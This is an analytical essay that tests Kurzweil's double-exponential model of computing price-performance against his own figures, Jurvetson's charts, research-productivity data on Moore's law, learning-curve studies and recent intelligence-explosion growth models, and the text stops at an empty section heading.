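Kurzweil described a sharper acceleration in prose than his formula produces. In the 2001 essay, he gave a doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950 and two years for 1950 to 1966, close to the formula's averages of 2.8 and 2.0 years. He also wrote that computing power doubled close to every year during the 1990s, but the formula averages 1.3 years for that decade and does not reach a one-year doubling time until 2015.

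The formula also gives higher levels than some of Kurzweil's other figures. He wrote that computing took ninety years to reach its first MIPS (a million instructions per second) per $1,000, and that it was now adding another every day. Adding 365 a year while doubling annually implies a level of about 500 MIPS, but the formula gives 2,500 for 2000. If the ninety years run from 1900, they end in 1990, when the formula already gives 11 MIPS. His remarks are loose, and gaps of five or ten times are small on a chart covering more than fourteen orders of magnitude. Still, the gaps show that the curve fits the machines only roughly, and he gives no measure of fit in the appendix.

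The bend in the curve is much larger than these discrepancies. An exponential through the formula's values for 1900 and 2000 has a doubling time of 2.1 years and reaches about 160 calculations per second in 1950. The formula gives 1.2, lower by a factor of nearly 140. If the values for 1900 and 2000 are right, even threefold errors in the figures for early machines could not explain this gap. The gap is good evidence against a single exponential for the whole century, but it does not single out a double exponential, since a curve with one sudden change in growth rate can pass through the same three points. The critic Ilkka Tuomi and others have disputed whether the acceleration was steady.

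### Several forecasts for 2030

The 2001 essay puts the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and the 2005 appendix at 10¹⁶, yet both give around 2023 as the date when $1,000 will buy one brain's worth of computing. The two are consistent because the formula passes the lower figure at the start of that year and the higher one towards the end. Kurzweil says that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move his dates by relatively few years, which is true if the curve is right. At the formula's pace for 2023, a tenfold error moves the date by three years.

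The same property can make large disagreements between his forecasts look minor. In the essay he writes that by 2030 $1,000 of computing will match about a thousand human brains, or 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second. The formula printed in the same essay gives 2.8 × 10¹⁸. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the main text of the 2005 book puts the figure lower still, at about 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s, a level that the formula in the book's appendix reaches around the end of 2025. AI Impacts reconstructs the book's argument for a Singularity in 2045 from this lower figure, so Kurzweil's best-known date does not seem to depend on the double exponential formula.

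### From a double exponential to a straight line

Kurzweil's forecasts still followed the accelerating curve in 2013. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said computers would be a billion times more powerful in 25 years. That takes 30 doublings, or one every ten months. The 2005 formula gives a 360-million-fold gain over the same 25 years, which is within a factor of three of his round number.

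In his latest book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil instead presents the trend as long-term exponential growth, "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. He says that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months, up from the twelve he gave in 2001. If growth were double exponential, the doubling time should have fallen since 2001, and the formula puts it at eleven months by 2023.

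Kurzweil keeps the name "law of accelerating returns" and writes that progress has continued to accelerate. But he now explains the law by saying that computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Such feedback is compatible with a constant growth rate, which results when the feedback exponent is exactly 1. He also writes that the early 2020s brought "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", the knee that in 2002 he thought many fields were reaching.

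The new chart covers 1939 to 2023 in constant 2023 dollars. *Halfway to the Singularity* (Letters from Prometheus, 2025) reports that the appendix lists machines from Konrad Zuse's Z2, an early German computer, to Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip, and that the newest fall about two orders of magnitude short of the 10¹⁶ forecast for 2023. Kurzweil says he chose the era of programmable computers to make the machines easier to compare, and that rough figures for older devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. The choice is reasonable, but it leaves out the decades when the 2005 formula grows most slowly, which removes much of the bend in the curve.

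In recent talks Kurzweil also calls the curve very nearly a straight line and gives a total gain of 75 quadrillion since 1939. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every eighteen months. The other numbers in the same talk do not match this total. He starts from 0.0000007 calculations per second per dollar and ends at 130 billion for a Google computer or half a trillion for a newer Nvidia chip, a gain of 186 or 714 quadrillion. In another talk the starting value is 0.00007, for a Zuse machine that he dates to 1941.

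A misplaced zero, his own or a transcriber's, probably explains most of the confusion. Growth from 0.000007 to half a trillion is a factor of 71 quadrillion, close to his total. That starting value also fits on the book's chart, whose axis begins at about a millionth. The error hardly affects the average doubling time, since a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings out of 56 and changes the average by about a month.

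The 2024 book says that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005 and 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959, which implies a gain of about 143 million times between 1959 and 2005. The gain before 1959 has to be calculated from the talks, which put computing per dollar at 0.000007 for 1939 and 130 billion for the Google computer in 2023.

| Period | Gain | Doubling time, recent figures | Doubling time, 2005 formula |
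|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | about 12,000 times | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1959–2005 | about 143 million times | 20 months | 18 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200 times | 16 months | 12 months |

By these figures, growth has been fairly steady since 1939, with a modest speed-up after 2005. Under the formula, the doubling time should fall by more than half over the same period. The top row is the least certain because it depends on one machine's uncertain value. If the 1939 value was ten times higher, the doubling times become 24, 20 and 16 months, a gentle but continuous acceleration. With either value, the acceleration is weaker than the formula requires.

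### Jurvetson's updated charts

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has been extending Kurzweil's chart for years. He posted a version on steve.blog in 2009 and confirmed to a reader that it used constant dollars. While preparing a 2016 post there, *115 Years of Moore's Law, Transcending Silicon*, he found that Kurzweil was updating the chart too. *Moore's Law over 120 Years*, posted on the blog by the end of that year, shows Nvidia graphics processors as the seven newest points, after thirty years in which conventional processors had led.

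Jurvetson continued to describe the curve as a double exponential on steve.blog, in *122 Years of Moore's Law + Tesla AI Update* (2021) and *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023). Both also say that general capabilities such as computation tend to follow "a pure exponential", which is a different claim. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), also on steve.blog, omits the phrase "double exponential".

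The 2021 and 2023 texts say that price-performance had doubled every year for the past 35 years. The figures in Kurzweil's 2024 book rule this out. They show a 1.6-trillion-fold gain since 1959, or about 40 doublings in 64 years. If 35 of those doublings had taken only 35 years, price-performance would have grown less than fiftyfold in the other 29.

The total gain on Jurvetson's chart rose from 10¹⁹ in the 2023 version to 10²¹ in the 2024 version. Rounding may account for part of the jump, because each tick on the vertical axis is a factor of 100. But the highest point in the 2024 version is a prediction for 2026 of what a chip from Mythic, a company in which Jurvetson has invested, might achieve if Mythic moved to a newer manufacturing process. Kurzweil also mixed forecasts with measurements in 2005, when he took the clock speeds on one chart from an industry roadmap for 2001 to 2016. Muehlhauser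 and Rieber note that actual speeds fell well short of the roadmap.

Some of the other recent points are estimates. Jurvetson first left out Google's AI chips because the company did not publish their cost or the performance of individual chips. After readers complained, he added them in 2021, assuming that each generation was twice as fast as the last. Google later gave him the real numbers, and he found he had slightly overestimated the chips' performance per dollar.

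AI chips also change what the chart counts. Their makers optimise them for 8-bit arithmetic, which uses much shorter numbers than most scientific computing needs, and a chip can do more of these operations per second. One reader argued in 2021 that the chart should measure the cost of completing a given task. Jurvetson replied that the chart is valuable because it applies to every kind of computation. The chart does need that generality to cover such a long period, but counting an 8-bit multiplication as equal to one with longer numbers gives the newest machines an advantage unrelated to falling prices.

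Dating the first points on the chart also takes judgement. Jurvetson plots Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that was never completed, at around 1900. When a reader objected that the design dates from 1837, Jurvetson answered that construction took place between 1890 and 1910. Moving the point to 1837 would considerably change the slope of the earliest part of the curve.

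The ticks on the chart's vertical axis are a factor of 100 apart, so almost any plausible machine appears close to the line. In 2016 Jurvetson calculated that Nvidia's GTX Titan X, at $1,200, delivered about 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000, and called this "perfectly on the line". The 2005 formula gives 6.5 × 10¹³ for that year, about seven times as much, but on the chart the gap is less than half the distance between ticks.

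The coarse scale also weakens both men's claim that the Great Depression and the world wars left no mark on the curve. If progress had stopped for five years in the 1930s, when price-performance was doubling about every three years, the loss would have been a factor of 3.2, or a quarter of a tick. Estimates for a single machine of the period disagree by about that much, so the chart could not show such a pause.

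## The loop between computing power and knowledge

Kurzweil explains the growth in price-performance as a feedback loop in which people use computers to learn how to build better computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he expresses this loop in equations with two quantities, V and W. V, the velocity of computation, is the same as price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a unit of money buys. W is "world knowledge", by which he means only knowledge about designing and building computers.

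### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil assumes that price-performance is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to price-performance:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Replacing V in the lower equation with c₁·W gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W. The feedback exponent is 1, so knowledge and price-performance both grow exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. Twice as much knowledge gives twice the computing power, which adds twice as much knowledge per year, so the yearly gain is always the same percentage. On these assumptions, the growth rate does not rise just because computers help to design better computers.

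To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that they grow exponentially, as N = c₃·e^(c₄t). Money multiplied by speed per dollar is total computing power, and he now makes knowledge grow in proportion to that total:

dW/dt = c₂·N·V = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially, so W follows a double exponential.

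All the acceleration comes from growth in the resources, N. The growth rate of knowledge rises each year by the same percentage as N, and if N stopped growing, knowledge would grow only exponentially. The model does not explain why the resources grow, because in its formula N depends only on the date.

Kurzweil's verbal account is different. In his contribution to Edge, he calls investment another positive feedback loop, in which people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. In that case N should depend on V or W and not on the date. If resources rise as some power s of knowledge, N is proportional to W^s and dW/dt is proportional to W^(1+s), so W grows hyperbolically for any s above zero. Modelling investment as a feedback loop in this way produces the singularity that Kurzweil rejects. The double exponential requires a far weaker response, with resources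 rising by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in knowledge, and he gives no evidence that investors behave like that.

Kurzweil's own numbers also conflict with the equations. In the formula he fitted to his machines, the growth rate doubles every 57 years, which is a rise of 1.2 percent a year. The model implies that resources grew at the same rate, or by a factor of only 3.4 over the twentieth century. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At 1.2 percent annual growth, the world would already have been spending nearly $300 billion a year on computation in 1900, when the industry barely existed. Resources clearly grew much faster, so price-performance should have accelerated much more than it did. At least one of the proportionalities in the model is too strong.

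### Innovations that add and innovations that multiply

Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that V is proportional to W, because independent innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit, a better wiring method and a faster algorithm each doubled a computer's speed, together they would make it eight times as fast. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already worked out what follows if each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W in suitable units.

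If people do all the research at a steady pace, dW/dt is 1 and V is e^t, which is Moore's law with no feedback at all. If computers do all the research, dW/dt equals V, and V becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought a mixture was most realistic, with people working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more:

dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

Here t is negative until the singularity at t = 0. The curve is almost exponential for a long time. If speed originally doubled every two years, the growth rate is still only a tenth above its original level seven years before the singularity. Computers contribute as much as people when V reaches 1, which happens one original doubling time before the singularity, or two years in this example.

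Kurzweil derives exponential growth from a feedback loop between computing power and knowledge, but Moravec derives it from people working at a constant pace without help from computers. Exponential growth in the historical record is therefore no evidence that the loop exists.

Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and because searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He found that a weaker version of the model still has a singularity if V is e^√W, but not if V equals W. There is also a singularity if V is W², which he reached by supposing that the number of computers grows with knowledge, as well as the speed of each one. Nobody has the independent measure of W needed to choose between these assumptions.

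Kurzweil lists similar variants in his appendix. One, dW/dt = C^W with C above 1, is equivalent to Moravec's case where computers do all the research. Kurzweil rejects this variant, along with dW/dt = W^a for a above 1, because they all lead to a singularity. He keeps the double exponential, dW/dt = W + W·ln W.

Kurzweil attributes the logarithm to a network effect. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network grows as the square of the number of its users, n. Kurzweil thinks this overstates the value, because the internet would not become twice as useful to him if it doubled in size. He assumes that the value to each user is proportional to log n, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n·log n. But this argument is about how useful a network is to its members, and it does not show that research speeds up in the same way.

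Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a version of this loop for research. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn from each other, then progress is proportional to A·log A. Ord finds this plausible but fragile, since progress falls below this level if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work.

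### The research equation

Economists allow for both effects in an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = c·R^p·A^q

A is the level of technology, R is the research input and c is a constant. The power p measures duplication. If p is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if p is lower, some of them repeat each other's work. The power q measures how existing technology affects further progress. If q is 1, a research team of constant size produces a constant growth rate. If q is below 1, the growth rate falls, which is what economists mean when they say that ideas get harder to find. Kurzweil's model with resources is the special case in which p and q are both 1, with W as the technology and N as the research input.

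Suppose that research input grows at a fixed rate n for reasons unrelated to the technology. The growth rate of A is g = c·R^p·A^(q−1), and g itself changes at the rate

p·n − (1−q)·g

The growing research input pushes g up, and the increasing difficulty of ideas pulls it down more strongly the higher g is. The two effects balance when

g = p·n / (1−q)

Growth therefore settles at a constant rate for every q below 1. A double exponential requires q to be exactly 1, so that nothing pulls the growth rate down. If g starts low, it follows a logistic S-curve up to its final level. Progress then looks like a double exponential for a while, even though technology has no effect on the research input.

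Now suppose that research input does depend on technology, as R = b·A^s. Substituting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = c·b^p·A^(q+p·s)

The feedback exponent is q + p·s, and growth is hyperbolic only if this exceeds 1, which means that s must exceed (1−q)/p.

In practice, research input can grow for both reasons. If it is proportional to A^s and also grows at a rate n from outside, then as long as q + p·s is below 1, growth settles at

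g = p·n / (1 − q − p·s)

The loop makes this constant rate higher but does not make it rise indefinitely. Better computers could therefore be speeding up research considerably without producing superexponential growth in the long run.

### What Moore's law implies

Moore's law is the best-documented test of the equation for computing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They used patents to estimate how much of that money went to semiconductors, then divided this amount by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers it could have hired. That number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, or growing 35 percent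 a year.

If q were 1, as in Kurzweil's model, and p were also 1, an eighteenfold rise in research input would have raised the growth rate by the same factor. By 2014, transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days. Instead, the growth rate hardly changed, so percentage growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18.

With p = 1, the steady growth rate is n/(1−q), so 1−q is 6.8/35, or 0.19, and q is about 0.81. Each time the transistor count doubled, chipmakers needed about 14 percent more researchers to double it again in the same two years. That increase compounded over the 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014. The equation implies that if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, chips in 2014 would have had about 1,100 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of about three million times as many, and the doubling time would have lengthened to almost eight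 years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density. It argues that the ease of writing down exponential models is no reason to expect a team of fixed size to manage that. The objection to the word is fair. Because q is well above zero, each researcher added about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. But superexponential growth requires the growth rate to rise, so the relevant measure is percentage growth per researcher, which fell.

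The estimate depends on which research counts:

| Research included | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | q, if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: spending weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8 times | 4.8% | 0.86 |
| Baseline | 18 times | 6.8% | 0.81 |
| Broad: all research by chip firms, less weight on conglomerates | 26 times | 7.6% | 0.78 |
| Intel alone | 347 times | 13.6% | 0.61 |

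The Intel row is the least informative. Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the increase reflects the growth of one firm. The other rows put q between 0.78 and 0.86. If the data miss research by early firms that later disappeared, the true increase was smaller and q is higher. Bloom and colleagues included firms such as Fairchild to limit this error. Ideas from other fields would mean that q is lower, since they make chip researchers look more productive than they were.

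A defender of accelerating returns could reply that ideas get harder to find within one technology, but that a new technology restores the pace, as the transistor did after the vacuum tube. Bloom and colleagues tested this idea for the whole American economy, where new products constantly replace old ones, and found that research productivity still fell. Research input has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while the productivity growth each researcher produces has fallen by a factor of 41. New technologies could still have kept research productivity constant in computing, but testing that would require research spending figures back to the age of relays.

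### How much of the research computing would have to do

For Moore's law, the feedback exponent exceeds 1 if s is above 0.19, meaning that each doubling of transistor density increases research input by more than 14 percent. This threshold does not depend on p, because (1−q)/p always equals n/g, the growth rate of research input divided by the growth rate of the technology.

One way to reach the threshold is for computers to do more of the research. Suppose that computing power per dollar rises in step with density and that laboratories keep spending the same amount on computers. If computing's share of research input is m, meaning that 1 percent more computing raises the input by m percent, then s equals m. The share would have to exceed 19 percent, though this minimum ranges from 14 to 22 percent across the narrow and broad measures.

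But that 19 percent comes on top of whatever computers already contributed between 1971 and 2014. The research figures of Bloom and colleagues include the money that firms spent on computers, but not the increase in what each dollar of computing bought, so the estimate of 0.81 already includes any help from faster machines. If computing's share rose by only 10 percentage points and other research input kept growing as before, growth would still be exponential, but its rate would settle at about 70 percent, which is a doubling every year.

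The loop could also reach the threshold if revenue from better chips pays for more research. Research input grew by about 14 percent for each doubling of density, which is exactly what a constant growth rate requires. If sales of better chips financed all of that increase, the loop was already at the threshold, with a feedback exponent of 1. The data would look the same if research input had grown for outside reasons. Outside growth explains the steady pace more easily, because it produces exponential growth for any q below 1, while the loop does so only if the feedback exponent is exactly 1. Chipmakers may also have treated a doubling every two years as a target and spent whatever was needed to meet it.

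Every loop between chips and research raises the question of how much the machines contribute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. It argues that AI may be different because AI systems could take over a growing share of research tasks, so that each advance speeds up more of the work.

### People, experiments and waiting times

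The calculation so far assumes that computers can keep replacing people in research without becoming less useful. If some tasks still need people, those tasks eventually limit how fast research can go. When machines do nine-tenths of a project's work instantly, the project still takes a tenth of its original time. More computing then adds hardly anything to research input, so s falls towards zero and the feedback exponent falls to q. For Moore's law, q is 0.81, so growth would slow unless people and money kept increasing.

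Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output, however plentiful the other becomes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this to AI software, where researchers need computing power to run experiments. If σ is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, AI researchers can set off explosive growth only if q is above 1. The paper describes a q above 1 as implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then also have set off explosive growth. If σ is above 1, explosive growth is possible. Published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1.

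The main reply is that the set of tasks that need people can shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. In this model the human staff limits total research, but halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the limit about sixfold. Progress can therefore speed up without full automation, as long as that share shrinks fast enough. The amount of computing that AI systems need for tasks they can already do must also keep falling, because otherwise a fixed supply of chips is spread over more and more tasks.

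Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion for several research sectors that help each other. They also model the investment loop that Kurzweil described only in words, in which higher output funds more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation advances quickly enough. The result depends heavily on that condition and is again about a formula. Tadepalli's reply also deals only with the need for people. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require, so it does not answer the objection about experiments.

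Waiting times are a separate limit, because faster computers cannot shorten every step of building and testing a new chip. Ord recalls a 1985 calculation by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff that fails because it ignores this limit. If computers did all the work behind Moore's law, each doubling of their speed would halve the time to the next. Doublings would take two years, then one, then six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. Accounting for the increasing difficulty of ideas, by setting q at 0.81 instead of 1, only extends this to about 4.7 years.

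Ord shows that a singularity is impossible if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time, regardless of how much progress each trip brings. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, continuous feedback makes A infinite after one unit of time. If A is updated only once per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is double exponential, so strong feedback with a fixed delay can produce Kurzweil's preferred curve. The delay justifies that curve better than his network effect does. But if each trip brings only a fixed percentage gain, growth becomes exponential once the trips cannot get any shorter. In Ord's examples, the time per trip ranges from seconds, for redesigning the software around an AI model, to decades, for replacing the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

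### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on AI software. The usual measure is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research input, which is the inverse of the threshold for s. For Moore's law it is 35/6.8, or about 5.1. Tadepalli estimates it for the amount of computing that AI systems need to do a fixed set of tasks, and also lists earlier estimates for other kinds of software:

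| Technology | Growth of technology ÷ growth of research input | Range | Share of research that must scale with the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5.1 | 2.6–7.3 | 19% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% |
| AI systems on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | over 100% |

The range for transistors covers different ways of counting research, while the other ranges reflect statistical uncertainty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also finds that software has probably improved faster than research input has grown. Tadepalli gives its range as 1 to 4.

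Tadepalli's 1.07 is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) divided by the growth rate of research staff (0.86 a year), both logarithmic. In the research equation with p = 1, this makes q only about 0.07, so each doubling of efficiency makes the next one almost twice as hard, compared with 14 percent harder for chips. If AI systems did all the research, s would be 1 and the feedback exponent would be about 1.07, barely above the threshold.

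The uncertainty is much larger than that margin. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. AI progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

The threshold is much lower for chips than for software. But chip research depends on factories, equipment and physical tests, so it is hard to raise the share that speeds up with computing, while AI systems could in principle do nearly all software research.

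## How production, investment and design tools feed back into hardware

Better computers can lead to still better ones without doing any research. A product gets cheaper to make as factories make more of it, and sales pay for the next factory. Design software runs on the latest machines, and a new technology can take over when an old one reaches its limit. These effects help hardware keep improving, but they make it improve faster and faster only under certain conditions.

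### Learning by doing

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Written as a formula, Wright's law is

C = C₁·Q^(−w)

C is the cost of one unit, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and Q is cumulative output, the number of units made so far. The exponent w measures how strongly experience lowers cost. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, between 1974 and 1992. Each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by 20 percent on average, which makes w about 0.32.

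The formula does not mention time. If a factory makes the same number of chips every year, its cumulative output takes longer and longer to double, so its costs fall more and more slowly. Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 what happens if output grows exponentially instead. When Q grows at a constant rate r, and C₀ is the cost at the start,

C = C₀·e^(−w·r·t)

Cost then falls exponentially, at the rate w·r. If cumulative output doubles every year, a memory chip with the average learning rate found by Irwin and Klenow gets 20 percent cheaper each year and halves in cost every 3.1 years. For learning alone to halve the cost every year, cumulative output would have to grow 8.6-fold each year. If w stays constant, cost can fall faster only if cumulative output grows faster.

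Output could speed up by itself if falling prices attracted enough new buyers. Suppose that sales rise by ε percent for every 1 percent fall in price, and that prices follow costs. Annual output is then proportional to C^(−ε), and since C is proportional to Q^(−w),

dQ/dt = k·Q^(w·ε)

This is the feedback equation again, with an exponent of w·ε. Growth is superexponential only if ε is greater than 1/w, which is 3.1 for the memory chips, so a 10 percent price cut would have to raise sales by 39 percent. If demand responds less strongly but also grows at a rate n for other reasons, output growth settles at n/(1 − w·ε). With an ε of 1.5, output grows at a constant rate of nearly 2n.

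*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) was the largest early test of Wright's law against its rivals. It covered 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The study fitted each formula to the early years of a series and checked its forecasts against the later years. Wright's law forecast best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls at a constant rate over time. A formula based on annual output did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of production.

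The two leading formulas performed alike for the reason Sahal had given. Cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law then give the same curve. They would disagree if the growth of output suddenly sped up, because only Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost. Nagy and colleagues had no such cases in their data, so their result supports exponential improvement over a few decades but is little evidence of whether more production causes faster improvement. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products. They also assumed that the forecaster knew future output, which nobody does in practice.

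Causes are hard to separate because experience lowers prices and lower prices raise sales. Nordhaus's *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* shows that estimates of learning are generally too high because they include progress that would have happened anyway.

The Second World War provided a better test, because the United States based its weapons orders on battlefield needs rather than cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and vehicles, and cost data for more than 500 military products. Production of one Ford armoured car rose to 400 a month by September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours to build each car kept falling. Across the data, accumulated experience and a general trend over time each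 explained about half of the fall in costs.

If that split applied to chips, doubling the growth rate of output would make costs fall about one and a half times as fast. This acceleration would end as soon as the growth rate of output stopped rising. The size of the effect also varied widely between military products, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for computers.

Chips also differ from armoured cars in that manufacturers replace them every few years. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright measured better manufacturing of a fixed design, whereas most progress in computing comes from new designs. Experience helps over the long run only if some of it carries over to the next product, and the evidence conflicts on whether it does. According to Lafond and colleagues, Irwin and Klenow found learning across generations in only two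 of their seven types of DRAM. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found it throughout the production of EPROMs, a kind of memory that keeps its contents without power.

Learning in chip factories also takes deliberate effort. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes it to work on raising the yield, the share of chips without faults. Some of the knowledge is specific to the site where engineers developed the process, so a firm effectively loses that knowledge when it moves the process to another factory.

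### Sales, data centres and the price of a factory

Computer sales also pay for the research and factories behind the next generation. Over the industry's first decades, this revenue grew much faster than the rest of the economy. According to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), chip-making rose from 0.04 percent of US GDP in 1958 to 0.77 percent in 1997. Its share grew by about 7.6 percent a year. At that pace, chips would make up the whole economy by about 2061, so this source of growth must eventually weaken.

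The cost of a chip factory has also been rising. According to Rock's law, one of the rules listed in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011), it doubles every four years, or grows by 17 percent a year. The factory cost per transistor can still fall. If the number of transistors on each chip doubles every two years, a factory built four years later that makes the same number of chips will produce four times as many transistors for twice the investment, halving the factory cost per transistor.

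But a manufacturer can keep building factories at the same pace only if its revenue also doubles every four years. The American industry almost managed this. GDP in current dollars grew by about 7 percent a year between 1958 and 1997, so chip-making grew by about 15 percent. Over those four decades, the industry needed most of its extra revenue to keep pace with factory costs. Research was also becoming more expensive.

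A leading-edge chip factory now costs about $20 billion. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC put its planned investment in three Arizona factories at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Its capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The company has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to 张's report on its October earnings call, *台积电法说会* (2026). Each project takes several years and the budget also covers equipment for existing sites, so dividing the budget by the number of projects would not give the cost of a factory.

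Spending on AI data centres has pushed the industry's revenue far above its old trend. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, or 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024. On these figures, their annual investment would nearly triple from 2024 to 2026, doubling about every 16 months.

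Part of that growth came from using a larger share of their cash, which they cannot repeat. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*, a Turkish report on the four companies' accounts, compares *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) figures for the first nine months of each year:

| First nine months | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $257 billion | $497 billion | 93% |
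| Cash from operations | $402 billion | $498 billion | 24% |
| Investment as a share of cash | 64% | almost 100% | |

From here on, investment can grow faster than the companies' cash flow only if they draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, has borrowed and plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, while Meta is considering $95 billion. Outside money can keep the boom going for some time, but investors will eventually want revenue to catch up. Some revenue is growing quickly, with cloud revenue more than doubling in a year at Google and rising by 39 percent at Amazon.

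Data-centre spending mostly increases the amount of computing rather than how much each dollar buys. It improves price-performance only through what suppliers do with their income, and much of it goes on buildings, power and cooling. TSMC's capital budget is about a twelfth of what the four companies are investing, and the average forecast that 张 cites puts that budget at $75 billion in 2027, a rise of about 21 percent. In the short run, a boom can keep prices high. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), and TSMC expects a gross margin of about two-thirds.

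Revenue can therefore raise the growth rate as long as it grows faster than the costs of factories and research. TSMC's forecast of 44 percent sales growth in 2026 is well above the 17 percent annual rise in factory costs under Rock's law. But weaker revenue can also lower the growth rate. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) expects a quick effect on chipmakers if the biggest buyers slow their spending.

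Some evidence also suggests that extra effort matters less than this account assumes. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites earlier work in which technologies kept improving exponentially even when the number of new patents did not grow exponentially, and takes this as a sign that the pace does not depend on effort. However, patents are a crude measure of effort, and the research spending behind Moore's law had to grow eighteenfold to keep the pace constant.

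### Computers that design computers

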